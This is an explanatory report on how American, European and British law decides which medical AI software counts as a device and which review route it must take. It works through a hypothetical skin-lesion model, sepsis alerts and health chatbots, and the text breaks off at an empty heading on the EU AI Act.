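# Safety review of AI in medical devices, and how regulation separates hobby projects from commercial deployment

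## Why some AI in medicine is reviewed before use and some is not

In most countries, software that diagnoses disease or helps a doctor diagnose it counts as a medical device, under the same laws as pacemakers and X-ray machines. If a device carries enough risk, its maker may not sell it until it has undergone premarket review, an examination by a regulator or a body the authorities have appointed. Much of the AI now in medicine has been reviewed this way, but a good deal has not, either because the software falls outside the legal definition of a device or because its maker keeps it at home, shares it as an experiment or builds it inside a hospital.

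Suppose a programmer trains a model on several thousand photographs of moles and other skin lesions so that it labels new photographs as suspicious or not suspicious. The programmer first runs it at home on pictures of their own skin, then posts the code and the trained model online, where anyone can download them. A hospital's dermatology department does so and runs the model on photographs of its patients. Finally, the programmer founds a company and sells the model as a phone app that tells customers whether to have a mole examined. The model could be identical at every stage, but its legal position changes with what the programmer claims for it and who receives it.

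A duty to seek review arises only if the software is a medical device and someone has supplied it or used it in a way the law covers. Whether software is a medical device depends mostly on its intended purpose, meaning what the maker says, or objectively shows, that it is for. A step counter can sell by the million without review because its maker claims nothing about disease. A lesion model on a programmer's laptop plainly has a medical purpose, but the programmer has not supplied it to anyone. Device law applies in full to an app that is a medical device and is on sale. Free downloads and hospital use are harder cases, and American, European and British law treat them differently.

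### The regulators and their rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the safety and effectiveness of medical devices. Its own staff review nearly all applications. Outside reviewers authorised by the agency handled only about 3 per cent of submissions for AI devices up to 2023, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

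In the European Union, which has no equivalent agency for devices, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the law and puts the CE mark on it. For medium- and high-risk products, it must first obtain a certificate from a notified body. Member states designate these organisations, which are often private companies, to check devices. National authorities supervise the notified bodies, police the market and can order dangerous products off it. Britain divides the work similarly. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the market and investigates incidents, while "approved bodies", the British counterpart of notified bodies, do most of the certifying.

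The rules that these bodies apply differ in legal force. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device and gives the FDA its powers over it. A regulation, in American usage, is a binding rule that an agency makes under a statute. Guidance is the agency's published advice on how to comply, and it is not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes how all three have been used for cybersecurity. For years the FDA relied on guidance and its regulation on quality management. In 2022 Congress added requirements to the statute, so the maker of a device that can connect to the internet must now submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after release. In February 2026 the FDA issued final guidance that partly addresses those requirements. A manufacturer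 may depart from the guidance if it can satisfy the statute some other way, but it must still submit the plan.

Regulations can also cover a single type of product. On 30 November 2026, the FDA codified its controls for software that analyses images from swallowed capsule cameras, a type it had first classified in December 2023. The controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). By contrast, the FDA stressed that its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI was neither draft nor final guidance and changed no policy, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Despite its name, the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is legislation that binds every member state directly, so it is closer to what Americans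 call a statute.

Guidance matters a great deal in practice, even when it isn't binding, because the FDA uses it to announce enforcement discretion, its choice not to enforce rules that legally apply to some class of products. At the start of 2026, the agency revised two guidance documents without notice or a vote in Congress, which freed some wellness features and some decision-support tools from device regulation, as MedTech Dive reported.

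Duties also differ in timing. Premarket duties fall on the maker before supply and grow with the risk of the device, while postmarket duties last as long as the product is in use. In the United States, basic postmarket duties, such as reporting adverse events and running a quality management system, apply to the makers of all devices, even those so harmless that they need no review. Regulators have mostly lacked a routine way to monitor how AI performs once hospitals have installed it. In December 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit that works on healthcare safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor AI-enabled devices in real use (ECRI, 2026). Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had told buyers the month before to decide how they would detect failures and who could take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).

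### How a model goes right or wrong

The programmer's photographs are the model's training data. Each has a label, ideally confirmed by biopsy, and during training an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If nearly all the photographs show pale skin, the model may do much worse on dark skin, and testing it on more photographs from the same collection will not reveal the problem. Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, told a conference in 2026 that developers must train on data that reflect the patients a device is meant for and should also validate the device on such patients, MedTech Dive reported.

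Two figures describe how often such a model is right. Sensitivity is the share of real cancers that it labels suspicious. Specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it labels not suspicious. Suppose, for illustration, that the lesion model has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent, and that it keeps both wherever people use it. What an alarm means still depends on how common cancer is among the lesions in front of it:

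| Per 1,000 lesions | Cancers | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App users at home | 20 | 18 | 2 | 196 | 8% |
| Patients referred to a clinic | 200 | 180 | 20 | 160 | 53% |

More than nine in ten alarms are false at home, while most are real in the clinic. This is one reason a claim about who should use a product matters as much as its code.

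The programmer can trade sensitivity against specificity. The model gives each lesion a score, and the programmer chooses the threshold above which a lesion counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more cancers but sends more healthy people to a dermatologist. Both figures also vary with the images the software is given. According to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage*, the radiology company Harrison.ai obtained clearance for a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, and reported a sensitivity of 89.2 per cent on scans with thin slices and 85.7 per cent on scans with thick slices, which means the program missed about one stroke in seven on the thick-slice scans.

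Performance can also change after release even if the model has not changed. Phone makers may alter their cameras, or a hospital may start to see different patients, so the photographs gradually stop resembling the training data. Engineers call the resulting loss of accuracy performance drift. Testing on stored images before release gives little more than a baseline. Medical Device Network reported that the FDA has said such tests are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing, real conditions.

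### Why review comes before sale

Someone who buys an app that checks skin lesions for cancer cannot tell from using it whether it works. If it labels a melanoma harmless, the buyer may find out only once the cancer has spread, and a refund or a lawsuit will not undo that. A flaw in the app can also harm more people than one dermatologist's repeated mistake, because every copy has the same flaw and thousands of people may act on its answers before anyone notices a pattern.

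The FDA also requires premarket review for some AI software used by professionals. In April 2026, it turned down a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software from this review under certain conditions. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists readily detect changes that could make such software unsafe, either by looking at the images themselves or through routine testing. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA answered that a patient's true condition may not be known until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell a correct alarm from a false one.

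The agency also drew on its own files. Over several years, it had put every application for one kind of detection software on hold, each time partly because of deficient performance testing or results. Many of the applicants already had an authorisation for similar software. A hold shows that an application was inadequate, but not that the product would have hurt anyone. Still, the holds are evidence against trusting makers to check their own new products because they have passed review before.

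Harrison.ai argued that delay also does harm. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company cited a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and said that AI assisted with only about 1 per cent of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. It proposed letting manufacturers with an existing clearance meet extra conditions instead, including monitoring after release. The FDA objected that the petition gave it no way to evaluate each manufacturer's plan.

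However, an AI device can pass review before sale because its output is accurate enough and it resembles an older product, without anyone having shown that patients fare better with it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and just three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

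### How much medical AI has passed review

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices, which are products that meet the legal definition of a device and use a trained model for part of their work. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) reported the latest update on 4 September 2026. IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries in that version, which includes decisions up to 29 June. Most are recent, with 42 devices authorised in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025.

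These totals are approximate. FDA staff compile the list from product codes and AI-related terms in public summaries, so the list can miss a device whose summary never mentions AI. The FDA has warned that the list is not exhaustive. The agency also adds older devices later, so counts taken in different months differ even for the same year.

Most of the AI devices on the FDA's list are in radiology. Pouyan Golshani, a radiologist at Kaiser Permanente, and colleagues classified the 1,430 devices they found on the list up to the end of 2025, and 76.5 per cent had gone through the FDA's radiology panel, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Radiology, cardiovascular medicine and neurology together accounted for 90.6 per cent. Pathology had nine devices and psychiatry had none. The newer version of the list is similar, with 1,230 devices in radiology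 and 154 in cardiology, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

Health workers often encounter AI that has had no premarket review. In a survey by ECRI, 37 per cent of respondents had encountered ambient scribes, which draft clinical notes from a recorded consultation. Decision support built into the patient record and chatbots or similar assistants had each been encountered by 31 per cent. Nine per cent reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Scribes and chatbots generate text, and the Congressional Research Service could find no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised by June 2026. After the agency's August discussion paper, MedTech Dive still reported that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. Unlike the programmer's private model, these tools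 are sold commercially and used in many patients' care. They go without premarket review largely because their makers present them as something other than medical devices.

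## When software counts as a medical device

American and European law both define a medical device by what it is for, so how a maker presents a product matters a lot. The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers any instrument, machine or similar article, including a component or accessory, that is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. It also covers articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The FDA quotes this wording in *General Wellness* (2026), its guidance on low-risk lifestyle products.

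Article 2(1) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) explicitly counts software as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. These purposes include diagnosing, treating, predicting and monitoring disease. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, revised its guidance on software in June 2025. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the group asks whether the software does more with data than store or transmit them, whether it is meant to benefit individual patients, and whether it has a medical purpose. The EU's Court of Justice also treated purpose as decisive in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem and the company Philips. It held that software could be a device if it used a patient's own data to identify unsuitable drugs, interactions or excessive doses.

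Neither definition depends on how the code works. A program that analyses images of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease is a device, but one that analyses the same images to decide who may enter a building is not. A product can also become a device by gaining a function. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, observed that software that only transcribes a doctor's notes would probably fall outside FDA oversight, but could fall within it if it also suggested diagnoses.

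### What shows a product's purpose

The US rule *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a product's intended uses by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. Their statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it can all show that intent. Their knowledge that people use the product for something they never advertised can also count against them. A maker therefore cannot avoid regulation simply by not saying what a product is for. A seller who intends a different use from the original maker's must label the product for the new use.

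The FDA adopted the current wording in 2021 over objections. One commenter argued that only promotional claims made in the marketplace should count. The agency replied in the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021) that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed". It took this point from the dissent of four Supreme Court justices in a 2000 tobacco case, in which the majority left the question open. The law firm Sidley complained in *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device* (2021) that the agency had replaced a standard based mainly on claims with a "potentially standardless concept". The complaint has some force, because a company controls its advertising but not what its customers do.

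The rule protects a company's device from acquiring a new intended use solely because the company knows that health professionals use it in an unapproved way. This protection applies only if the device is already lawfully on the market, through authorisation or an exemption from review. It does not cover a product that has never had a lawful medical use, or consumers' use of a product on themselves.

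The FDA can weigh a maker's notice that a product is "not a medical device" against everything else, so the notice helps when the rest of the product is consistent with it. In one of the FDA's examples, a wearable sensor for elite athletes estimates lactate and haemoglobin. The maker labels it for exercise only and disclaims any diagnostic use, and the agency accepts it as a wellness product if the maker has validated the readings. The same notice would do little for a product whose screen compares readings with diagnostic thresholds, because the FDA looks at the interface and functions as well as the label.

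European law ties a product's purpose more closely to the manufacturer's own materials, chiefly the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. A disclaimer may in principle carry more weight there, but an advertisement that contradicts it also counts. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies a weakness in relying on stated purpose. A manufacturer may say that its software only informs a doctor's decision, but whether the software drives that decision depends on how doctors use it.

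### The four criteria for decision support

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the American definition of a medical device, including programs for hospital administration, patient records and healthy living. It also removed clinical decision support, which is software that helps a health professional decide about a patient's care, but only if the software meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

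The software must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or sensor, or a pattern, which the FDA takes to mean repeated measurements. A program that reads a pre-diabetic patient's laboratory glucose results and lists next steps for the doctor to consider meets this criterion. One that reads a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes and warns the doctor of low blood sugar does not, because the monitor's readings form a pattern. The agency concedes that single and continuous measurements lie on a continuum, but it counts even five successive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern.

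The software must also use medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines, whose relevance to the patient is supported by well-understood and accepted sources. Software that matches a patient's diagnosis to current treatment guidelines for influenza or high blood pressure meets this requirement. In a webinar on the guidance, two FDA officials described a product that does not (Faruq and Deoras, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). It summarises a radiologist's written findings and proposes a diagnosis, but nobody can verify that the information it relies on comes from an accepted source.

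Under the third criterion, the software must support a health professional or make recommendations to one, without replacing or directing that person's judgement. A ranked list of treatments shown to a glaucoma patient's doctor meets this criterion. Decision support for patients or carers cannot use this exclusion, so a calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take before a meal does not qualify.

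Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. The FDA's examples include two very similar products. One ranks approved cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It meets this criterion because it provides the full study reports, explains how its makers chose the studies and identifies those that best match the patient. The other ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but it is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies.

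This last criterion is especially hard for trained models to meet. The FDA describes a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails because the doctor cannot tell what information it used from the patient's record, whether its developers kept training and test data separate, or which variables most influenced the answer. Software for urgent decisions also fails, however well its maker documents it, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check it. The agency is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion.

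The MDR has no matching exclusion. Software that informs a diagnosis or a choice of treatment is generally a device in Europe even if a doctor can check every step of its reasoning.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published new versions of its decision-support and wellness guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the decision-support guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

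The largest change to the decision support guidance concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, software could escape device status only if it offered a list of options. Critics said this forced developers to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course, according to *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* by Danzis and Dworkin (2026), lawyers at Covington & Burling. The FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It has not changed its reading of the statute, so such software is still legally a device, and a later administration could start enforcing the rules again. Danzis and Dworkin also point out that the guidance does not define how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

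The new policy covers, for example, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA said in 2022 that it should regulate software that gives a risk score or probability. The agency will still regulate the same program if it predicts whether an event will happen within the next 24 hours.

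The agency also stopped treating urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion, but kept it as a reason to fail the fourth. Since the new discretion applies only to software that meets every other criterion, software that makes urgent recommendations still does not qualify. Sumant Ranji, a physician who directs a centre on diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, read the changes more broadly, writing in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that even fairly specific recommendations for acutely ill patients might now avoid regulation as devices. The FDA's examples are mostly at odds with this reading. The discretion covers software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single course of care, but not software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury.

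The change's effect on generative AI is less certain. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more*, predicted that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. The guidance provides a basis for this prediction. One of its examples of the discretion is software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to give a doctor a list of possible diagnoses, or a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable. A language model could produce such a list, but to qualify it would also have to draw on accepted sources and show the doctor the basis for each suggestion. The FDA has not explained how a language model might do that.

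The FDA reversed its position on wellness products. In September 2025, months after a warning letter to the maker of one wearable, it announced that devices measuring blood pressure needed authorisation and could not count as wellness products. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* contrasts that statement with the new policy, which allows such devices to count as wellness products. A wristband may now use an optical sensor to estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose if its maker offers the figures solely for wellness. The product must not pierce the skin, use risky technology, replace an authorised device or prompt any specific medical action. If its figures look like clinical ones, the maker must have validated them.

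A wristband that reports blood pressure along with sleep and pulse can qualify as a wellness product. A glucose sensor with tiny needles cannot, because the needles pierce the skin, even if its maker markets it only for learning about food and warns diabetics not to use it. A wellness product may include a message that seeing a professional could help, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal. Danzis and Dworkin observe that makers must validate clinical-looking figures but may not claim clinical accuracy, which makes advertising awkward.

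According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the legal definition of a medical device excludes software that promotes a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. It does not exclude software that links healthy habits to a chronic disease, or wellness hardware, but the FDA uses its enforcement discretion and chooses not to enforce device requirements for them.

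### A lesion model described as educational

Suppose the programmer releases the skin-lesion model as an app that labels a user's photo of a mole "suspicious" or "not suspicious", with a notice that it is "for educational purposes only". The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses an image of a lesion and the skin around it to identify whether the lesion is malignant or benign. A phone picture counts, because the agency treats any image as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. The law firm McDermott had already concluded from the 2022 version of the guidance that medical images could include a personal smartphone photo of a spot (McDermott, *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*).

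The four criteria matter only if the app has a medical purpose. The programmer could argue that its purpose is to teach, but the design makes that hard to believe. The app asks for a picture of the user's own skin and returns the judgement that a worried person wants from a dermatologist. Using the mild word "suspicious" does not help the programmer's case much either. The FDA regards software as a device if it finds a possible irregularity in a patient's heartbeat and recommends further tests, just as it does software that diagnoses the condition.

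An app that showed students a fixed library of photographs and tested them on the known diagnoses would have a much better claim to be educational. An app can also mention skin cancer and still be a wellness product. The FDA accepts one that reminds people to stay out of the sun when ultraviolet levels are high, because this may help reduce their risk of the disease.

The app would probably count as a medical device in Europe too. It analyses data for the benefit of an individual, and any sales text inviting people to check their moles would show a medical purpose despite the notice.

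### A sepsis alert with features removed

Sepsis, a severe response to infection, causes nearly 270,000 deaths a year in the United States and needs quick treatment. In 2024, the FDA authorised the first software tool for early detection of sepsis. Hospitals had already been using such software without FDA review, MedTech Dive reported that year. One widely adopted tool came from Epic, which sells electronic record systems. A study found that it predicted sepsis poorly, and the FDA issued stricter guidance in 2022 after the resulting scrutiny, according to MedTech Dive.

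Software that searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is a device under the current guidance, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. Gottlieb (2025), in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, wrote that many makers of record systems had limited their software's features to avoid "costly and uncertain regulation". Scott Gottlieb led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, so he was well placed to hear such complaints, but he named no company or product.

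The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, describes a hypothetical sepsis tool in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). The tool could tell a doctor that a patient has a 20 to 30 per cent chance of sepsis within 24 hours and recommend immediate antibiotics, but its designers have it show an unranked list of options instead. The foundation also gives figures for the time and accuracy lost through such choices, without saying where the figures come from.

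Under the January guidance, those designers would gain little. They would not have needed to remove the ranking, because the FDA accepts prioritised lists. Removing the percentage would not be enough, because a tool that detects sepsis and prompts staff to act still supports an urgent decision. They would probably have to remove the detection and the alarm as well, leaving a page that shows a doctor the latest test results beside guidelines for treating infection. The software also could not analyse hourly readings of heart rate and oxygen, because the FDA counts them as a pattern. The page might help a doctor who already suspected sepsis, but it would not alert staff to a patient nobody was worried about.

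Gottlieb would let makers of record systems sell such tools without premarket review if they met FDA criteria for design and validation, and the agency would check the results in use. Epic's tool weakens the case for this approach, because hospitals adopted it widely although it predicted sepsis poorly. Software can also keep the alert and pass review. On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared software from Bayesian Health that continuously monitors hospital records and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High", according to Innolitics' *K250680 · Bayesian Health, Inc* (2026). Doctors are not supposed to diagnose or predict sepsis from the flag alone.

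### A chatbot that answers health questions

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their health records and ask about test results, appointments and wellness. The company says the product supports medical care and "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that it is still a medical device.

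Under the statute, a product is a device if any of its functions is intended for diagnosing disease, even if another function only encourages healthy living. The exclusion for decision support would not cover a chatbot whose users are patients.

Martin and Peile also argue that the FDA may infer intent from a product's design and from what the maker knows of its use, so OpenAI's disclaimer alone does not determine intent. The 2021 rule supports their argument. It protects companies that merely know of an unapproved use, but that protection would not apply to an unreviewed product used by consumers.

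Their next premise is that people will ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to save the time and cost of seeing a doctor. OpenAI has acknowledged that users of its original chatbot routinely ask about health. This premise is surely right as well, but a company's knowledge of a use is only evidence that it intends that use.

To close the gap, Martin and Peile argue that if OpenAI has built no guardrails to stop people seeking a diagnosis, their absence is an intentional design feature, which would make diagnosis from symptoms part of the product's intended use. This is the weakest step in their argument. A company may leave a use open because it wants that use or because blocking it would interfere with others. For example, a chatbot that refused every question about symptoms could hardly help someone prepare for an appointment. The same reasoning would also make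 a search engine a medical device if its owner knew that people look up their symptoms and did nothing to stop them.

The argument that chatbots are general-purpose information tools, more like a library than a diagnostic test, is strongest for an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about medicine along with questions about cooking and tax. European law lends the argument some support, since under the MDR's preamble general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in healthcare. The argument is less convincing for a product with "Health" in its name that invites people to upload their medical records. Martin and Peile similarly contrast health chatbots with older websites such as WebMD, which do not tailor their answers to a user's records.

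The libertarian magazine Reason, in *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI*, argues that light regulation gives people cheaper and quicker access to care, an argument that does not depend on how a medical device is defined. It points to Doctronic, an AI service in Utah that renews prescriptions for $4, and to people who already use ChatGPT for a second opinion on laboratory results. It also cites an estimate that AI could save 5 to 10 per cent of US health spending, but that estimate assumes widespread adoption of AI across healthcare, not just the use of unreviewed chatbots.

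For someone who would otherwise see no doctor, a chatbot's advice should be compared with no advice at all. Goodman and Morgan, who study the safety of clinical AI, accept that patients could soon get better health advice at little or no cost. But they worry that AI is much worse at admitting uncertainty or asking for help than at passing medical exams, and that companies may have little incentive to correct this without regulation. This weakness matters most for people who have no doctor to catch a confident mistake.

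The FDA did not resolve the dispute in January. Danzis and Dworkin found that neither guidance document directly addresses medical chatbots, whether for doctors or consumers. If the agency decided that a health chatbot was a device, it would still have to work out how to review it.

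## Risk classes and the routes to authorisation

Once software counts as a medical device, its risk class determines how much scrutiny it receives before sale. The class depends on the device's purpose and how badly it could harm a patient if it went wrong, and the model's sophistication hardly matters. The United States has three classes and the European Union has four, and the same product can be classified at different levels in the two systems.

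### The three American routes

The FDA has divided devices into generic types and assigned each to Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (high risk). Most Class I types need no premarket review. Class II types generally go through the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the statute, and Class III types need premarket approval (PMA). The De Novo procedure covers low- and moderate-risk products that match no existing type. Most AI devices have fallen into Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service.

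A maker using 510(k) must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device of the maker's choosing that is already lawfully on the market. FDA staff first check whether the two devices have the same intended use, and the application fails if they do not. The staff then compare the technology. The new device may work differently from its predicate, but the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. A program that flags suspected strokes can therefore use as its predicate an earlier program that does the same job with a different neural network, provided tests show that the new one is as safe and effective.

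The maker submits all this in an electronic template, and FDA staff check within 15 days that the file is complete. By about the sixtieth day, they either continue the review with informal questions or put it on hold with a formal request for more information, which the maker has 180 days to answer. The FDA then clears the device or finds it not substantially equivalent.

A new device with no suitable predicate falls into Class III by default, however harmless it is. De Novo lets its maker ask for a lower class. The FDA must be satisfied that general rules, alone or with "special controls" written for the new type, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Special controls can include particular performance tests or warnings on the label, and every later device of that type must meet them. The capsule-camera software whose controls the FDA codified in November 2026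 took this route. Once a company has paid for De Novo, its competitors can use its device as their predicate and take the cheaper 510(k) route. The sepsis tool that the FDA authorised in 2024 went through De Novo, while Bayesian Health needed only a 510(k) two years later.

PMA requires the maker to supply valid scientific evidence, normally including clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. It involves no comparison with a predicate. The FDA usually inspects the manufacturing too and may consult a panel of outside experts, but the agency makes the decision.

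| Route | What the maker must show | Standard fee, year to September 2026 | FDA's target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a lawfully marketed device | $26,067 | 90 days |
| De Novo | That controls can make a new type of device reasonably safe and effective | $173,782 | 150 days |
| PMA | Reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective | $579,272 | 180 days, or 320 with an outside panel |

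The FDA resets its fees every October, but the statute fixes the 510(k) fee at 4.5 per cent of the PMA fee and the De Novo fee at 30 per cent. Small businesses pay a quarter of the standard amount. The review-time targets count only the days when the FDA has the file, so a maker that spends five months answering questions waits much longer than the target shown in the table. The FDA aims to meet these targets for 95 per cent of 510(k) applications, 90 per cent of PMA applications and 70 per cent of De Novo applications.

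The Congressional Research Service counted roughly 1,450 AI devices in June 2026. Well over 90% had come through 510(k), most of the rest through De Novo, and fewer than 1% through PMA. Strictly speaking, very little medical AI is "FDA-approved", because the agency "approves" devices under PMA but "clears" them under 510(k).

### Judging a new model by an old one

Critics objected to 510(k) long before anyone used it for AI. In a 1996 case about a pacemaker lead, the US Supreme Court observed that the process was concerned with equivalence rather than safety. In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee, convened at the FDA's request, concluded that comparison with a predicate could not establish that a device was safe and effective. The committee recommended replacing the process, but the FDA kept it.

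The objection is stronger for trained models. Two hip implants of the same shape and alloy will probably behave alike in the body, and an engineer can inspect both. But two lesion models with the same intended use, type of input photograph and pair of output labels can fail on quite different patients because their makers trained them on different collections, and a description of the software will not show this.

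The comparisons also form chains. Suppose a first device catches 95 per cent of cancers, and the FDA accepts a successor that catches 94 per cent as near enough. If that successor becomes the predicate for a third device, and so on, the fifth successor could catch 90 per cent, with each device only one percentage point worse than its predicate. The example is hypothetical, and reviewers can refuse a predicate or ask for a comparison with something better, but requiring equivalence does not by itself prevent this decline.

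Defenders reply that 510(k) has always required more than resemblance. The comparison covers performance testing, and for many types of AI software the special controls specify what the maker must test. The holds that the FDA cited when it rejected Harrison.ai's petition are good evidence that its staff read the results. Sending each new radiology program through PMA would also multiply the fee by 22 and add clinical studies, which small companies could rarely afford, even though these programs often differ little from those hospitals already use.

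This addresses the criticism that nobody tests the new model, but it does little to resolve doubts about the predicate, the older device it is compared with. If it is unclear whether the predicate benefits patients, it is also unclear whether a successor that only matches it does. Lunde's search for outcome studies suggests that such doubt is common.

### Rule 11 and the notified body

In the EU, devices fall into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of rising risk. Rule 11 of the MDR classifies software by the harm that a wrong decision could do. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is also in Class IIa, or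 in Class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in Class I.

Almost any medical program informs a decision about diagnosis or treatment, so little software falls into that last category. *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, an analysis by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, says the rule leaves virtually no medical software in Class I. The maker of ordinary Class I software declares for itself that the product meets the law, while the maker of software in any higher class needs a certificate from a notified body.

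The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The body audits the company's quality management system, which includes its procedures for designing and testing products, handling complaints and correcting faults. It also examines the technical documentation, which covers the intended purpose, the risk analysis, the software's design and testing, and the clinical evaluation. It examines this file for every Class III device, but generally for only a sample of the manufacturer's Class IIa and IIb devices, so it may certify a company without having read the full file on each of these medium-risk products. After certification, it audits the company at least once a year and must also make unannounced visits. A certificate lasts at most five years.

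Europe has no counterpart to the FDA's table of fees and targets. Notified bodies set their own prices, and there have been constant complaints about how long they take. An EU evaluation found that the rules had caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays for patients, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a summary from the European Parliament's research service. In May 2026 the European Commission adopted an implementing regulation meant to make notified bodies' assessments more predictable and consistent. The industry association MedTech Europe welcomed the regulation in *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026).

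### Where the skin-lesion model falls

The closest American precedent for the programmer's model is DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light into a lesion and analyses the reflected light. The FDA authorised it through De Novo in January 2024 and created a Class II device type for software that helps physicians assess lesions they already find suspicious. If the programmer's company sold its model to family doctors for the same job, it could name DermaSensor as its predicate. It would still have to persuade the FDA that phone photographs, taken with different cameras and in different lighting, raise no new kinds of questions.

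The consumer app is much further from that precedent. Its users are not physicians, and no one has judged their moles suspicious beforehand. Because its intended use is different, the comparison would fail at the outset, and the company would have to use De Novo or, if the FDA thought no set of controls could reduce the risk enough, PMA. The agency has required PMA for melanoma detection before, when it approved MelaFind, an imaging device for dermatologists, in 2011.

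In Europe, the class depends on how one reads Rule 11. A missed melanoma can kill, so on a literal reading the app is in Class III. The company would answer that the app only advises people whether to have a mole examined and that a doctor makes the diagnosis. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance gives this argument some support. Under it, the class depends on how much the software's output contributes to the decision as well as how serious the patient's condition is, so Class IIa or IIb might be arguable. But the argument works only for lesions the app labels suspicious. Someone whose melanoma it labels "not suspicious" may never see a doctor, in which case the app has made the decision.

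DERM, a system for assessing skin lesions, poses the same problem in a clinic. Its British maker, Skin Analytics, announced in 2025 that it had obtained a Class III certificate under the MDR. Clinic staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens, and DERM can rule out cancer without a dermatologist looking at the picture. The programmer's app would give the same kind of reassurance, but from photographs that users take themselves, so there seems little reason for it to face a lighter review than DERM. Even if the company successfully argued for Class IIa, it would still need a notified body to assess the app.

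### The AI Act's second layer

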